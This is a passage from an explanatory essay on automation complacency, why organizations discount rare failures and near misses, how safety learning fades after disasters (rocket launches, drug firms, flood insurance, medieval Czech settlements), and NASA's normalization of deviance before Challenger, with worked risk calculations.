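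The objections leave the basic finding in place but weaken the usual interpretation of it. People with other work to do can become worse at noticing the failures of a steadily performing automated system within half an hour. It is much less certain that they monitor the system less than the risk warrants, or that a growing sense of safety is the reason. Calling people complacent after an accident explains very little unless someone can show how much checking was appropriate and how much they did.

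### From a person to an organization

An organization can be complacent even if all its employees are careful. A technician may carry out every scheduled generator test while her managers, after ten years without a power cut, reduce the tests from twelve a year to two. The evidence for organizational complacency therefore differs from the evidence for individual complacency, and includes budgets, staff lists and test logs.

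A simple calculation gives a standard for test intervals. Suppose a test costs c and a total failure costs L, the fallback develops faults at a rate λ, and demands arrive at a rate μ. With a test every T years, the yearly cost is roughly c/T for the tests plus μLλT/2 for the expected total failures. The sum is lowest when

T = √(2c/(μλL)).

Suppose a test costs $5,000, a total failure costs $2 million and the fallback develops a fault once in 20 years on average. If the primary system fails once in 10 years, the best interval between tests is one year. If the organization buys a primary system that fails once in 100 years, the best interval rises to a little over three years. Managers who then test every three years are justified in trusting the new system. If they stop testing, the expected loss rises over time towards $20,000 a year, whereas tests and failures together cost about $3,200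 a year at the best interval.

Staffing and spending need similar standards. A hospital might work out that two people on every shift must be able to run a ward on paper charts, and then count how many staff have done so in the past year. It should also check whether the person assigned to the paper system has time set aside for it, since their week may already be full.

A shortfall alone would not establish complacency, because organizations can also be overloaded or lose skills. If a hospital halves its spending on generator tests in a year when it halves all maintenance, it is probably short of money. If it reduces only the generator tests after years without a power cut, while similar hospitals that recently had one keep theirs, complacency is much more likely. There is no such evidence for the Glória funicular, since nothing indicates that Carris once had a brake-testing programme and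 wound it down as the years passed without a cable break.

The laboratory experiments cannot fill this gap. They last hours, and the automation fails often. In the air traffic control experiment, it missed a conflict about every 15 minutes on average, whereas an organization may go 15 years without needing its backup. The participants also monitored the automation, which corresponds to the primary system rather than the backup. None of these experiments measured whether people maintain a backup while the primary system runs well.

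The proposed mechanism does not necessarily apply to organizations either. In the experiments, a person's attention moves from one task to another within seconds. A budget committee meets a few times a year, works from written records and can take as long as it likes. An engineer may have the job of defending the test programme, or a regulator may require the tests. Such arrangements could prevent the neglect seen in individuals, but they could also make it worse if each department assumes that another is looking after the backup.

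Some researchers have begun to look beyond the single operator. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) proposes studying automation failures in systems of several people and several machines. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, notes that even the classic findings about individuals come from trained operators in narrow domains, and leaves open whether they apply to the general public's use of AI. Applying them to a budget committee is at least as large a step.

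In the 1993 experiment, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. This suggests that an organization could try giving a small team no duty except the fallback, so that more urgent work would not distract it. But after enough years without a failure, managers would see the team as an easy way to save money. The experiment does not account for this risk, because it had no equivalent of a manager who could abolish the monitoring task.

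## Why rare failures are discounted and near misses count as successes

In laboratory experiments the automation fails every few minutes, but a manager in charge of a real fallback may never see anyone need it. If the primary system has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any given year, a manager who stays ten years has an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of seeing no failure. The manager would have to stay 35 years to be more likely than not to see one.

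Suppose a fallback costs $30,000 a year and prevents a loss of $2 million whenever the primary system fails, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. The fallback is worth the money because it saves $40,000 a year on average. If 100 managers each run such a system for ten years, they spend $30 million in total on fallbacks and can expect about 20 failures, so the fallbacks save them about $40 million. But only about 18 of the managers have a failure in that time. The other 82 each spend $300,000 on a fallback they never use.

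Those 82 can truthfully report that the fallback has cost money every year and has never helped them. Ten years without a failure are very weak evidence about a small risk, as the arithmetic of zero failures showed, but they are all the experience the manager has.

### Learning the odds by experience

People deciding whether to back up a hard drive seldom know the odds that it will fail, so they go by what has happened to them so far. Psychologists call this a decision from experience, as opposed to a decision from description, in which people are told the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two using 100 students at the Technion in Haifa.

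One of their six problems closely resembles the choice of whether to pay for a fallback. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is like the cost of upkeep, and the gamble is like having no fallback. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss.

Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked, free of charge, to see what came up. When they felt ready, they picked one button for a single draw that paid two cents a point. Only 36 per cent of the students who read the odds gambled, compared with 72 per cent of those who pressed the buttons.

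| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
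| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to the readers. With an 80 per cent chance of winning 4, for example, the rare outcome is winning nothing, so ignoring it makes the gamble more attractive. The difference between the groups averaged 36 percentage points and was statistically significant in every row except the fifth.

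Most of the students had pressed too few times to learn the odds. The median was 15 presses per problem, or about seven per button, and nearly half of people who press a button seven times will never see an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance of occurring on each press. Larger samples mislead people too. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, 285 will see such an outcome exactly twice, which is its true rate, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never.

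In the fallback problem, all 12 students who experienced the large loss less often than its true rate predicted then gambled. Of the 13 who experienced it at least as often as predicted, six (46 per cent) gambled. That share is not far above the 36 per cent among students who had read the odds, although the numbers are very small.

### Is the sample the whole explanation?

According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains why people choose differently when they learn about rare events from experience than when they read the odds. If so, people who have seen a rare event as often as it really happens should choose as they would after reading the odds. The remedy for a manager with little experience of failures would then be a longer record, perhaps pooled from many similar sites.

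*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) is the largest test of whether people choose differently when they learn about risks by sampling outcomes than when they read the odds. It covers more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. When one option was safe and the other risky, the two groups' choices differed by about 20 percentage points, and by more when the rare outcome was rarer. When both options were risky, the difference nearly disappeared on one of the two measures and shrank a good deal on the other.

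Keeping a fallback looks safe only to someone who assumes it works. For a manager who suspects the backup generator is dead, keeping it and dropping it are both risky, and these results give much less reason to expect that experience will lead that manager to drop it.

Small samples were the largest cause of the difference. When participants chose how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 per cent of trials. But when Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which a participant's sample matched the true odds to within a tenth, a difference remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials to analyse, so sampling error can't be the only cause.

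Researchers haven't settled what explains the rest. People may give too little weight to rare events even when they have seen them as often as their true probability predicts. Of 32 published analyses that tried to measure this, 12 found too little weight and 14 found too much. People may also rely mainly on the latest outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. Wulff and colleagues found the same pattern across many experiments, but only where participants decided when to stop, not where the experimenter fixed the number of draws. A manager can't decide how many years of evidence to collect, so these experiments offer little support for the idea that eight quiet years make a manager give less weight to an outage before them.

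The setting differs from management in other ways. Paying participants according to their choices made no detectable difference to the size of the gap, but the sums were small, and a loss of 32 points cost a student 64 cents. More importantly, a student who never saw the large loss did not know it was possible, whereas a hospital manager has certainly heard of power cuts. A manager also renews the budget every year and lives with each year's result, which the button experiment did not reproduce. Greg Barron and Ido Erev had used the same six problems in 2003 with people who chose repeatedly and won or lost points each time. In the fallback problem, those people took the gamble about 60 per cent of the time.

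Stated odds can distort choices too. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people choosing between gambles with stated odds act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. A board that relies on a consultant's report may therefore spend too much on a fallback, and a manager who has run the plant for ten years without a failure may be right to object. Hertwig and colleagues give a medical example of the same disagreement. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen.

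### The hot stove effect

People keep using a primary system, so an accident or other evidence can eventually correct a mistaken belief that it is reliable. But they can stop trying a manual procedure, and then a mistaken belief about it may go uncorrected. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

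The effect requires only that results vary from one trial to the next and that people repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. If an option's first result is better than its long-run average, people try it again and later results correct their opinion, but after a first result that is worse than average they avoid the option, so their opinion stays wrong.

Suppose 200 hospital wards each have a paper procedure for ordering drugs when the computer is down. The procedure is equally likely to take 20 minutes or 60, so it averages 40. The alternative is to wait for a restart, which always takes 44 minutes. Each ward tries the paper procedure once, then keeps using it only while its own average is below 44 minutes.

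After one trial, 100 wards believe that the procedure takes 20 minutes and 100 believe that it takes 60. Every ward is wrong, but the average belief, 40 minutes, is correct. The 100 wards that believe it takes 60 minutes then stop using it. Of the other 100, half have a slow second trial, which raises their estimate to 40 minutes, and half have another fast one. The average belief across all 200 wards is now 45 minutes, which makes the procedure look slower than waiting. After a third trial the average is nearly 47 minutes, and 125 wards have given up the procedure even though it is faster than waiting. If all the wards had been made to continue, the average belief would have stayed at 40 minutes and the individual errors would have shrunk.

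Researchers usually attribute an organization's caution and resistance to change to its culture or its members' dislike of risk. Denrell and March offer this mechanism as an alternative explanation. Each ward in the example acts sensibly on what it has seen, so the mechanism doesn't depend on poor reasoning. Denrell and March also found that learning more slowly weakens the bias, because a single bad result counts for less, but slow learners take longer to abandon options that really are poor.

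Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who keep using a disappointing option but use it less than the others. A ward that cuts its paper drills from monthly to yearly after a bad one still collects some evidence, but too slowly to correct its opinion soon.

A manual procedure is especially exposed to this because the staff have never done it before, so the first trial is usually worse than average even without bad luck. In a hospital ward's first drill, for example, the forms might be in the wrong cupboard, two people might write up the same order, and the drill might take 70 minutes. A third drill might take 35, but the ward sister has already told the managers that paper doesn't work, and they don't want to disrupt another afternoon to test it again. They may also blame the procedure for faults that the drill was meant to reveal, such as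 the misplaced forms, which someone could move in five minutes.

The model applies less where people have no choice. When the computer fails and nobody can restart it, the ward's staff must use paper whatever they think of it, and a regulator can make drills compulsory. A bad first drill may also reflect a real flaw in the procedure. If the paper forms leave no room for allergies, more practice will not help, and the hospital should replace the procedure.

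### Judging a manager whose luck held

An organization that has never had a disaster may still have had several near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. These should give it some of the experience with failure that it lacks, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people count them as successes instead.

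In one study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space project. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to a success, others to a near miss, and others to a failed mission. Participants rated the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, while their ratings after the failure were significantly different from both. The NASA participants made the same judgement as the students, so familiarity with the field did not prevent people from judging a near miss like a success.

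Dillon and Tinsley suggest that when an organization fails to hold managers accountable for near misses, both the organization and the managers lose a chance to learn. That is a fair conclusion from the ratings, but most near misses come to light only because somebody reports them, and people who expect a bad rating for one may keep quiet.

In the second set of studies, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, using estimates of the damage that driving might do to its wheels. All of them read data on past failures, and Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier course.

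Participants who had read about near misses felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish felt risk, how dangerous a situation seems, from statistical risk, the probability someone would calculate. They speculate that felt risk comes from association, because people now associate the situation with a good outcome, while statistical risk is calculated by following rules. If they are right, a risk register is a poor guide to how a manager will act. The entry for a generator failure can stay at 2 per cent for ten years while the people who sign it become less worried.

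### When a near miss should reassure people

A near miss might justify some confidence, because a disaster was possible and didn't happen, but whether it does depends on what people count as the result.

Suppose a hospital generator fails to start during a power cut, but a technician who happens to be in the building starts it by hand before the batteries run out, and no ward loses power. Assume that a good generator fails to start automatically once in 100 attempts and a bad one once in 10. The technician is in the building half the time and can always start the generator by hand. Before the power cut, the hospital thought its generator was equally likely to be good or bad.

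If the hospital records that the generator failed to start, the probability that the generator is bad rises from 50 to 91 per cent, because a bad generator fails to start ten times as often as a good one. If the hospital records only that the power stayed on, the probability falls slightly, to 49 per cent, because under these assumptions a bad generator keeps the power on in 95 per cent of attempts and a good one in 99.5 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the second omits the failed start, which is the most informative fact. Managers who read only a monthly summary of interruptions will make the second calculation without knowing what it omits.

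Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied how people interpret near misses, mainly in natural hazards such as hurricanes. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that the researchers call a near miss "resilient" when people see it as a disaster that the system avoided, and "vulnerable" when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. People who see a near miss as resilient take fewer precautions against the next hazard than people who don't. Those who are told about the harm that nearly occurred are more likely to protect themselves than those who have heard only the reassuring version.

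Dillon thinks the change is in how people perceive the danger and its consequences, not in how likely they think the event is, which agrees with the rover study. Repeating the probability to complacent managers may therefore achieve little, because they may already accept it. Describing how the wards went dark while the technician was still on the stairs might be more effective.

*Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that professional risk experts, like members of the public, behaved less protectively after near misses involving floods and hurricanes. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes outcome bias in pilots, who judged the quality of decisions partly by how the flight ended and judged close calls much like flights that had gone well.

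AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state after people had evacuated and Hurricane Fran threatened it later in the year. Dillon, who built on their work, reports that they found no "cry wolf" effect and that the needless first evacuation played only a minor part in decisions about the second. People who evacuate and return to an intact home have had a false alarm, which may feel different from sitting through a storm unharmed. Even so, the case is a reason not to assume that every harmless episode makes people careless.

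According to Design World, a study of NASA's anomaly records from 1989 to 2010 by Peter Madsen and his colleagues found that the agency recognized more of its near misses as such when its leaders stressed safety and the project's significance. These records can't prove that the leaders' emphasis was the cause, since a frightening event could have prompted both the emphasis and the reporting.

*Lessons learned in blood* (Tinsley, 2023) is about why organizations fail to use near misses to prevent disasters. Tinsley writes that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses. That is a good reason to examine near misses, but it doesn't show how likely any particular one is to lead to a disaster. Estimating that would also require counting the near misses that led to nothing, and few people write articles about those.

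### Learning from samples of one or fewer

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examined the general problem in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), which asks how an organization can learn about a kind of event that has happened only once or never.

The first proposal is that an organization should learn more from the few events it has. Most reviews focus on the final outcome, but an event also includes many smaller decisions and results, and people with different jobs will notice different ones. A hospital that has had one long power cut in 20 years could record how long each ward took to find its torches, which telephone numbers were wrong, and where the nurses' account differs from the engineers'. This would give it dozens of observations, but all from the same night, and it may learn nothing about heating from a power cut in August.

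Their other main proposal was to treat what happened as one of several possible outcomes and to study the alternatives. Some of these are near-histories, events that almost took place. Near misses are more common than disasters, so including them enlarges the sample considerably. If the manager with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a failure also has a 10 per cent yearly chance of a near miss, the chance of seeing neither in ten years is 0.88^10, or 28 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for seeing no failure. March and his co-authors also saw that a near miss can support opposite conclusions, a difficulty that the later experiments explored. When a pilot avoids a collision, one airline may conclude that collisions are a real threat and another that its pilots can be trusted to avoid them.

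When an organization has had neither failures nor near misses, people can construct hypothetical histories. They might ask what would have happened if the technician who started the generator had been at home that night. This takes very little effort and can reveal a dependence nobody had noticed, in this case on one man's working hours.

The objection is that people who imagine a failure make no new observations. They only work out the consequences of what they already believe, including their mistakes. If Carris's engineers had imagined a broken cable on the Glória funicular while believing that the air brake could hold a loose car, they would have imagined the car stopping. A vivid story can also seem more probable than it is. In the early 1980s Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic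 relations the following year. They asked another group about a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can't be more likely together than either one alone.

March, Sproull and Tamuz were aware of this danger and distinguished the reliability of learning, which is how far people in an organization share an interpretation, from its validity, which is whether the interpretation is correct. After rehearsing a scenario together, a whole management team may agree on an interpretation that is wrong. The team can reduce this risk by ending each imagined history with a claim that someone can check, such as that the night porter can start the generator alone.

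## How organizations learn from a disaster and forget it again

After a disaster, managers no longer have to imagine one, so for a while they will pay for tests, training and spare equipment that they might have refused a year earlier. Researchers have tried to measure how much people learn after a disaster and how long that learning lasts, mostly by studying rocket launches, drug companies and floods.

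### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied whether organizations that launch rockets into orbit improve through success, failure, or both. They examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a failure changed with several factors at once, including the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success but said it might occur in other settings, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports.

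Madsen and Desai also estimated how fast knowledge fades, by letting old experience count for less each year. After one year, organizations had 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stay constant, half the knowledge from a failure is gone in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in about eight months. After 20 years, a tenth of the knowledge from a failure would remain. They inferred all this from launch results and did not test what engineers knew.

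*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that regressions of this kind can find learning where there is none. Suppose a machine fails at random on 1 per cent of its runs and never improves. If its runs are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group is a string of successes ending in one failure, because that failure puts the next run into the next group. The failure always comes when the group's count of past successes is highest, so successes appear to make failure more likely. The regression offsets this by estimating that past failures make failure less likely. In simulations, random data produced statistically significant "learning" far more often than the one time in 20 that the test should allow.

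The paper then examined 111,719 liver transplants in the United States. The usual regression showed strong learning from patients' deaths, but it showed about twice as much when the deaths were randomly generated. The paper then used a more careful test of whether a death within a day of surgery changed the next patient's risk of dying at the same hospital. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die, and deaths further back in the previous ten operations made no clear difference. But the average hospital takes about three months to perform ten transplants, so this test would miss learning at a hospital that spent a year rewriting its procedures.

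The paper did not reanalyse the launch data, and Madsen and Desai's model may have avoided some of the problem. Their result is plausible, but the figures of 89 and 34 per cent are too uncertain to use for planning.

People can also learn from success. Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino reported in 2013 that heart surgeons did better the more past successes they had, and worse the more past failures. They used a similar regression, but it is biased towards finding that people learn from failure, so the bias can't explain their result.

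What people learn also depends on the kind of failure. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that accident rates fell more after errors with varied causes, mainly at specialist airlines. An executive gave them an example. Within one year, a pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on another plane's engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that both crews had been hurrying to leave on time. Similarly, if a hospital's generator runs out of fuel once and the paper forms are missing the next time, somebody may ask who is in charge of the backups. If the generator runs out of fuel both times, the hospital will probably just change its fuel order.

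### Drug companies

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that firms swing between attention to safety and attention to other goals, such as innovation or efficiency. They developed the theory from NASA's history. NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 after letting many of its post-Challenger reforms lapse. They tested the theory on all the firms that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1997 to 2004.

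Of the 146 firms, 48 had a serious error in that period, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. These errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get FDA approval for a new one, and having to add a boxed warning to a label. After such an error, firms applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more, and published more articles on new clinical trials, but these changes then faded. The researchers took the drop in patent applications as a sign of less attention to innovation, and the increases in testing and publishing as a sign of more attention to safety.

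This pattern looks more like a shift of attention or money than a loss of knowledge. A firm that had only lost its safety experts might run fewer trials, but would have no obvious reason to apply for more patents.

A firm may also return to developing new drugs without having forgotten its error. Regulators may demand extra trials after a serious error, and the firm may simply have completed them. To tell whether it has forgotten, a researcher would have to work out how much testing its drugs still needed, just as a charge of complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough. The eight-year period is also a short time in which to see a firm learn, forget and fail again.

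### Flood insurance

Flood insurance is closer to a fallback, because a household pays for it every year and uses it only after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of all policies in the US federal flood programme to compare communities before and after major floods, including 643 floods between 1990 and 2007. Owners decided each year whether to buy, and the price did not depend on whether their own home had flooded, so a change in the number of policies was a reasonable sign that owners saw the risk differently.

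The number of flood insurance policies per person was steady before a flood, rose 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its old level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable. Even at the peak, most households had not changed what they did. Some of the rise may not reflect worry, since federal disaster aid can require recipients to keep flood insurance.

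Communities that had not flooded also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with one that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. It was no larger in communities closer to the flood, or in those with a history of floods similar to the flooded county's. People can evidently learn from a disaster they only see on the news, but they may not consider how relevant it is to their own risk.

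For someone who knows the local record, one more flood should make little difference. After S floods in t years, a standard estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

(S + α)/(t + α + β),

where α and β represent what the person believed before seeing the record. If both are 1, this is Laplace's rule. A household that has seen a flood every ten years for 50 years would put the yearly chance at 6/52, or 11.5 per cent. Another flood the next year would raise it only to 7/53, or 13.2 per cent.

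Gallagher found that this formula could not match both the sudden rise in purchases and the fast decline. A version that gives less weight to older years fit much better. Suppose each year counts for 80 per cent as much as the year after it. The 50 years together then count for only as much as five full years. The same new flood raises the estimate from 16 to 30 per cent, and after nine years without a flood the estimate is back at 16 per cent.

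A newer result is harder to explain by forgetting. Petkov and Ortega's *Learning from experience* (2025) found that the increase in insurance policies after one large storm flood disappeared within three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. People inside and outside the zone should forget at about the same rate. Perhaps those outside learned from the flood that the water could reach them, which those inside already knew.

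### Villages on the Vltava

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied a much longer period, using 1,293 towns and villages founded in the present Czech Republic around the time of seven extreme floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845. For each flood, they compared settlements founded in the 25 years before it with those founded afterwards by how high they stood above the nearest watercourse.

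In the first 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements on higher ground. In the next 25, they built at about the old elevation again, and this did not clearly change over the following two generations. Fanta and his colleagues conclude that people respected the danger only while eyewitnesses were alive to describe it.

The comparison with the rest of the country weakens this conclusion. The researchers used that region as a control, but new settlements there also moved uphill after the floods, and by more than those in the Vltava basin. They reply that the same floods probably hit much of the control region too. That may be right, but it leaves them without an unflooded area for comparison. They also found no significant change after the floods in the share of new settlements within the area that a once-in-a-century flood would cover, based on 252 settlements.

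The founders may have remembered the danger and still chosen the riverbank, because they needed water every day and faced a great flood only once in several generations. Another weakness is that archaeologists can date some medieval settlements only to within a century, although most of the settlements are later and have better dates.

A household has to renew its flood insurance every year, but a village built on high ground stays there after everyone has forgotten why. Similarly, a hospital that moves its generator out of the basement after a flood will keep that protection longer than one that only promises to test the generator more often.

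### A simple model of fading memory

Hydrologists have put this rise and fall into equations. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, modelled how floods and human settlements affect each other, and Viglione et al. (2014) used a model of this kind to study collective memory, willingness to take risks and trust in flood protection. In its simplest form, the memory part has two rules. A flood that does damage D immediately raises a community's awareness M:

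M → M + kD,

where k is how strongly people react to damage. Until the next flood, awareness falls by the same fraction μ each year:

dM/dt = −μM, so M(t) = M₀e^(−μt),

where M₀ is the level just after the flood. The half-life, the time awareness takes to fall by half, is ln 2/μ, or about 0.69/μ.

Suppose a long power cut raises a hospital's awareness to 100, awareness then halves every five years, and managers stop paying for generator tests once it drops below 20. Without another power cut, they stop paying after 11.6 years. For simplicity, assume each new power cut brings awareness back to 100.

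| Years between power cuts | Awareness just before the next one | Years without tests by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 28.4 |

Real power cuts come at irregular intervals. If they come at random and once in ten years on average, 31 per cent will arrive more than 11.6 years after the last one, by which time the tests have stopped. If they come once a century on average, 89 per cent will. Doubling the half-life to ten years reduces the first figure to 10 per cent but the second only to 79 per cent. Remembering for longer therefore helps a lot when failures are fairly common, but very little when they are rare.

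Flood researchers call a similar problem the levee effect, and *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015) includes it in its account of changing flood risk. A levee keeps out the small floods that used to remind people of the danger, so they may build more behind it and lose more when a large flood comes over the top. Similarly, a more reliable electricity supply can spare a hospital the short outages that reminded staff they need backup power, leaving it less prepared for a long one.

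The data support the model only roughly. Gallagher found that costly floods and less costly ones raised insurance purchases by about the same amount, but in the model, awareness rises with damage. The steady rate of decay is also doubtful. *Improving Representation of Collective Memory in Socio-hydrological Models* used a survey of 683 people on the Ningxia floodplain in China to compare the exponential curve with a two-part curve, in which one part represents memories passed on by talking and the other represents memories kept in physical records. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the two-part curve scored 0.97 and the exponential 0.91. Among city residents, the scores were 0.95 and 0.59. A more flexible curve usually fits better, but the gap among city residents is large.

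Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, apply the same idea to firms. In their simulation, attention to safety grows after a serious error and then declines at a rate proportional to its current level. Firms that concentrated on safety made fewer errors, and so learned less from failure. This result is a useful warning to well-run organizations, but it isn't evidence that real firms forget, because Liu and Triantis built the decline into the model and used no new data.

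### Why the effort fades

The same decay rate can have different causes. Suppose a hospital starts monthly generator tests after a blackout, and ten years later runs only two a year. The people who remember the blackout may have left. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, only 35 per cent of those who were there will remain after ten years. The hospital may have lost the report explaining the monthly tests when it changed its computer system. Staff may know why the tests matter but be busy with a new building. Or the board may have compared the costs with the risk and decided, perhaps correctly, that two tests a year were enough.

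The launch study cannot distinguish these causes because its estimate of fading knowledge combines them all. The drug company results suggest that the cause is attention or budgets, but not which of the two.

Gallagher looked most closely at turnover and found conflicting evidence. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers had not learned about the flood. But counties where many people moved in each year did not differ significantly from counties where few did. He had only community totals, so he could not tell whether a policy lapsed because its owner had forgotten the flood or had sold the house.

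He also tried a model in which nobody forgets, but newcomers, who arrive at the average rate of 5.5 per cent a year, count only the years since they came. The model matched actual purchases under many starting assumptions. At that rate, about 60 per cent of residents would remain nine years after a flood, so departures alone could not remove the whole effect. Years without a flood account for part of the decline, because each one is evidence that floods are rare to someone who has only a few years to count.

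Of the causes of forgetting, these studies cover lost records the least. People recorded the Vltava floods in chronicles, but Fanta and his colleagues doubt that this affected where anyone built. If they are right, even a perfect accident report may not change how an organization behaves.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Training new staff will not restore tests that the board has decided to cut, and a bigger budget will not help much if none of the remaining staff know how to run the tests.

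Decisions about safety also depend on who has influence. Investors and new executives may want to spend money on other things, while journalists, regulators and campaigners push for safety, especially just after a disaster. The Becker's Hospital Review article *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* summarizes Polidoro's view that this outside pressure weakens as public attention moves on, and that early success in preventing another failure makes managers feel safe. An engineer who remembers the disaster and wants to keep the tests then has fewer allies.

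Blame can stop people learning in the first place. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations handle failure, asked executives what share of the failures in their organizations deserved blame, and they usually said 2 to 5 per cent. But they said 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy. These figures are only impressions, but if they are roughly right, employees have a good reason to keep quiet about failures. Madsen and Desai likewise advise leaders not to stigmatize the people involved in a failure.

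An organization may fail to learn even a clear lesson from another. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had never made the changes.

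## Normalization of deviance: Challenger and Columbia

An organization can stop fearing a danger that it still knows about. Engineers inspected the space shuttle's booster seals after nearly every flight, recorded the damage, and discussed much of it before later launches, yet they came to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, sees no harm result, and in time treats the departure as acceptable.

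Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a decision that ends in success, or just without obvious failure, sets a precedent for the next one. Newcomers may object at first, then go along once they hear the reasoning and learn that this is how the organization works.

"Deviance" here means exceptions that NASA accepted through an official process, not misconduct. Vaughan expected misconduct when she began studying Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but in the National Archives she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making such decisions and consistently followed it. People who break a rule usually know they are breaking it, whereas NASA's managers were following a process and put their reasons for accepting exceptions on file.

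*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this process with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers weigh the danger against the benefits and knowingly take the risk. People who have normalized a danger sincerely believe that it is small.

Complacency, as defined earlier, means checking less than the risk requires. An inspector who skips half her inspections is complacent. If she passes cracks that she would have rejected five years ago, she has normalized a deviation, whether or not she also skips inspections.

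### How each acceptance became the next baseline

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan traced a five-step cycle that NASA repeated for years. The shuttle's tenth flight, in February 1984, is an example. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. Rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints kept hot gas from escaping.

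| Step | After the tenth flight |
|---|---|
| Signal of potential danger | Engineers find that hot gas has eroded O-rings in two joints |
| Official acknowledgement | Thiokol files a problem report, and Marshall starts tracking the problem |
| Review of the evidence | Thiokol calculates that gas can remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and cites a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed |
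| Official acceptance | NASA's highest-level review agrees to fly again, accepting that some erosion may occur |
| Launch | The eleventh flight returns safely in April 1984, with another eroded O-ring |

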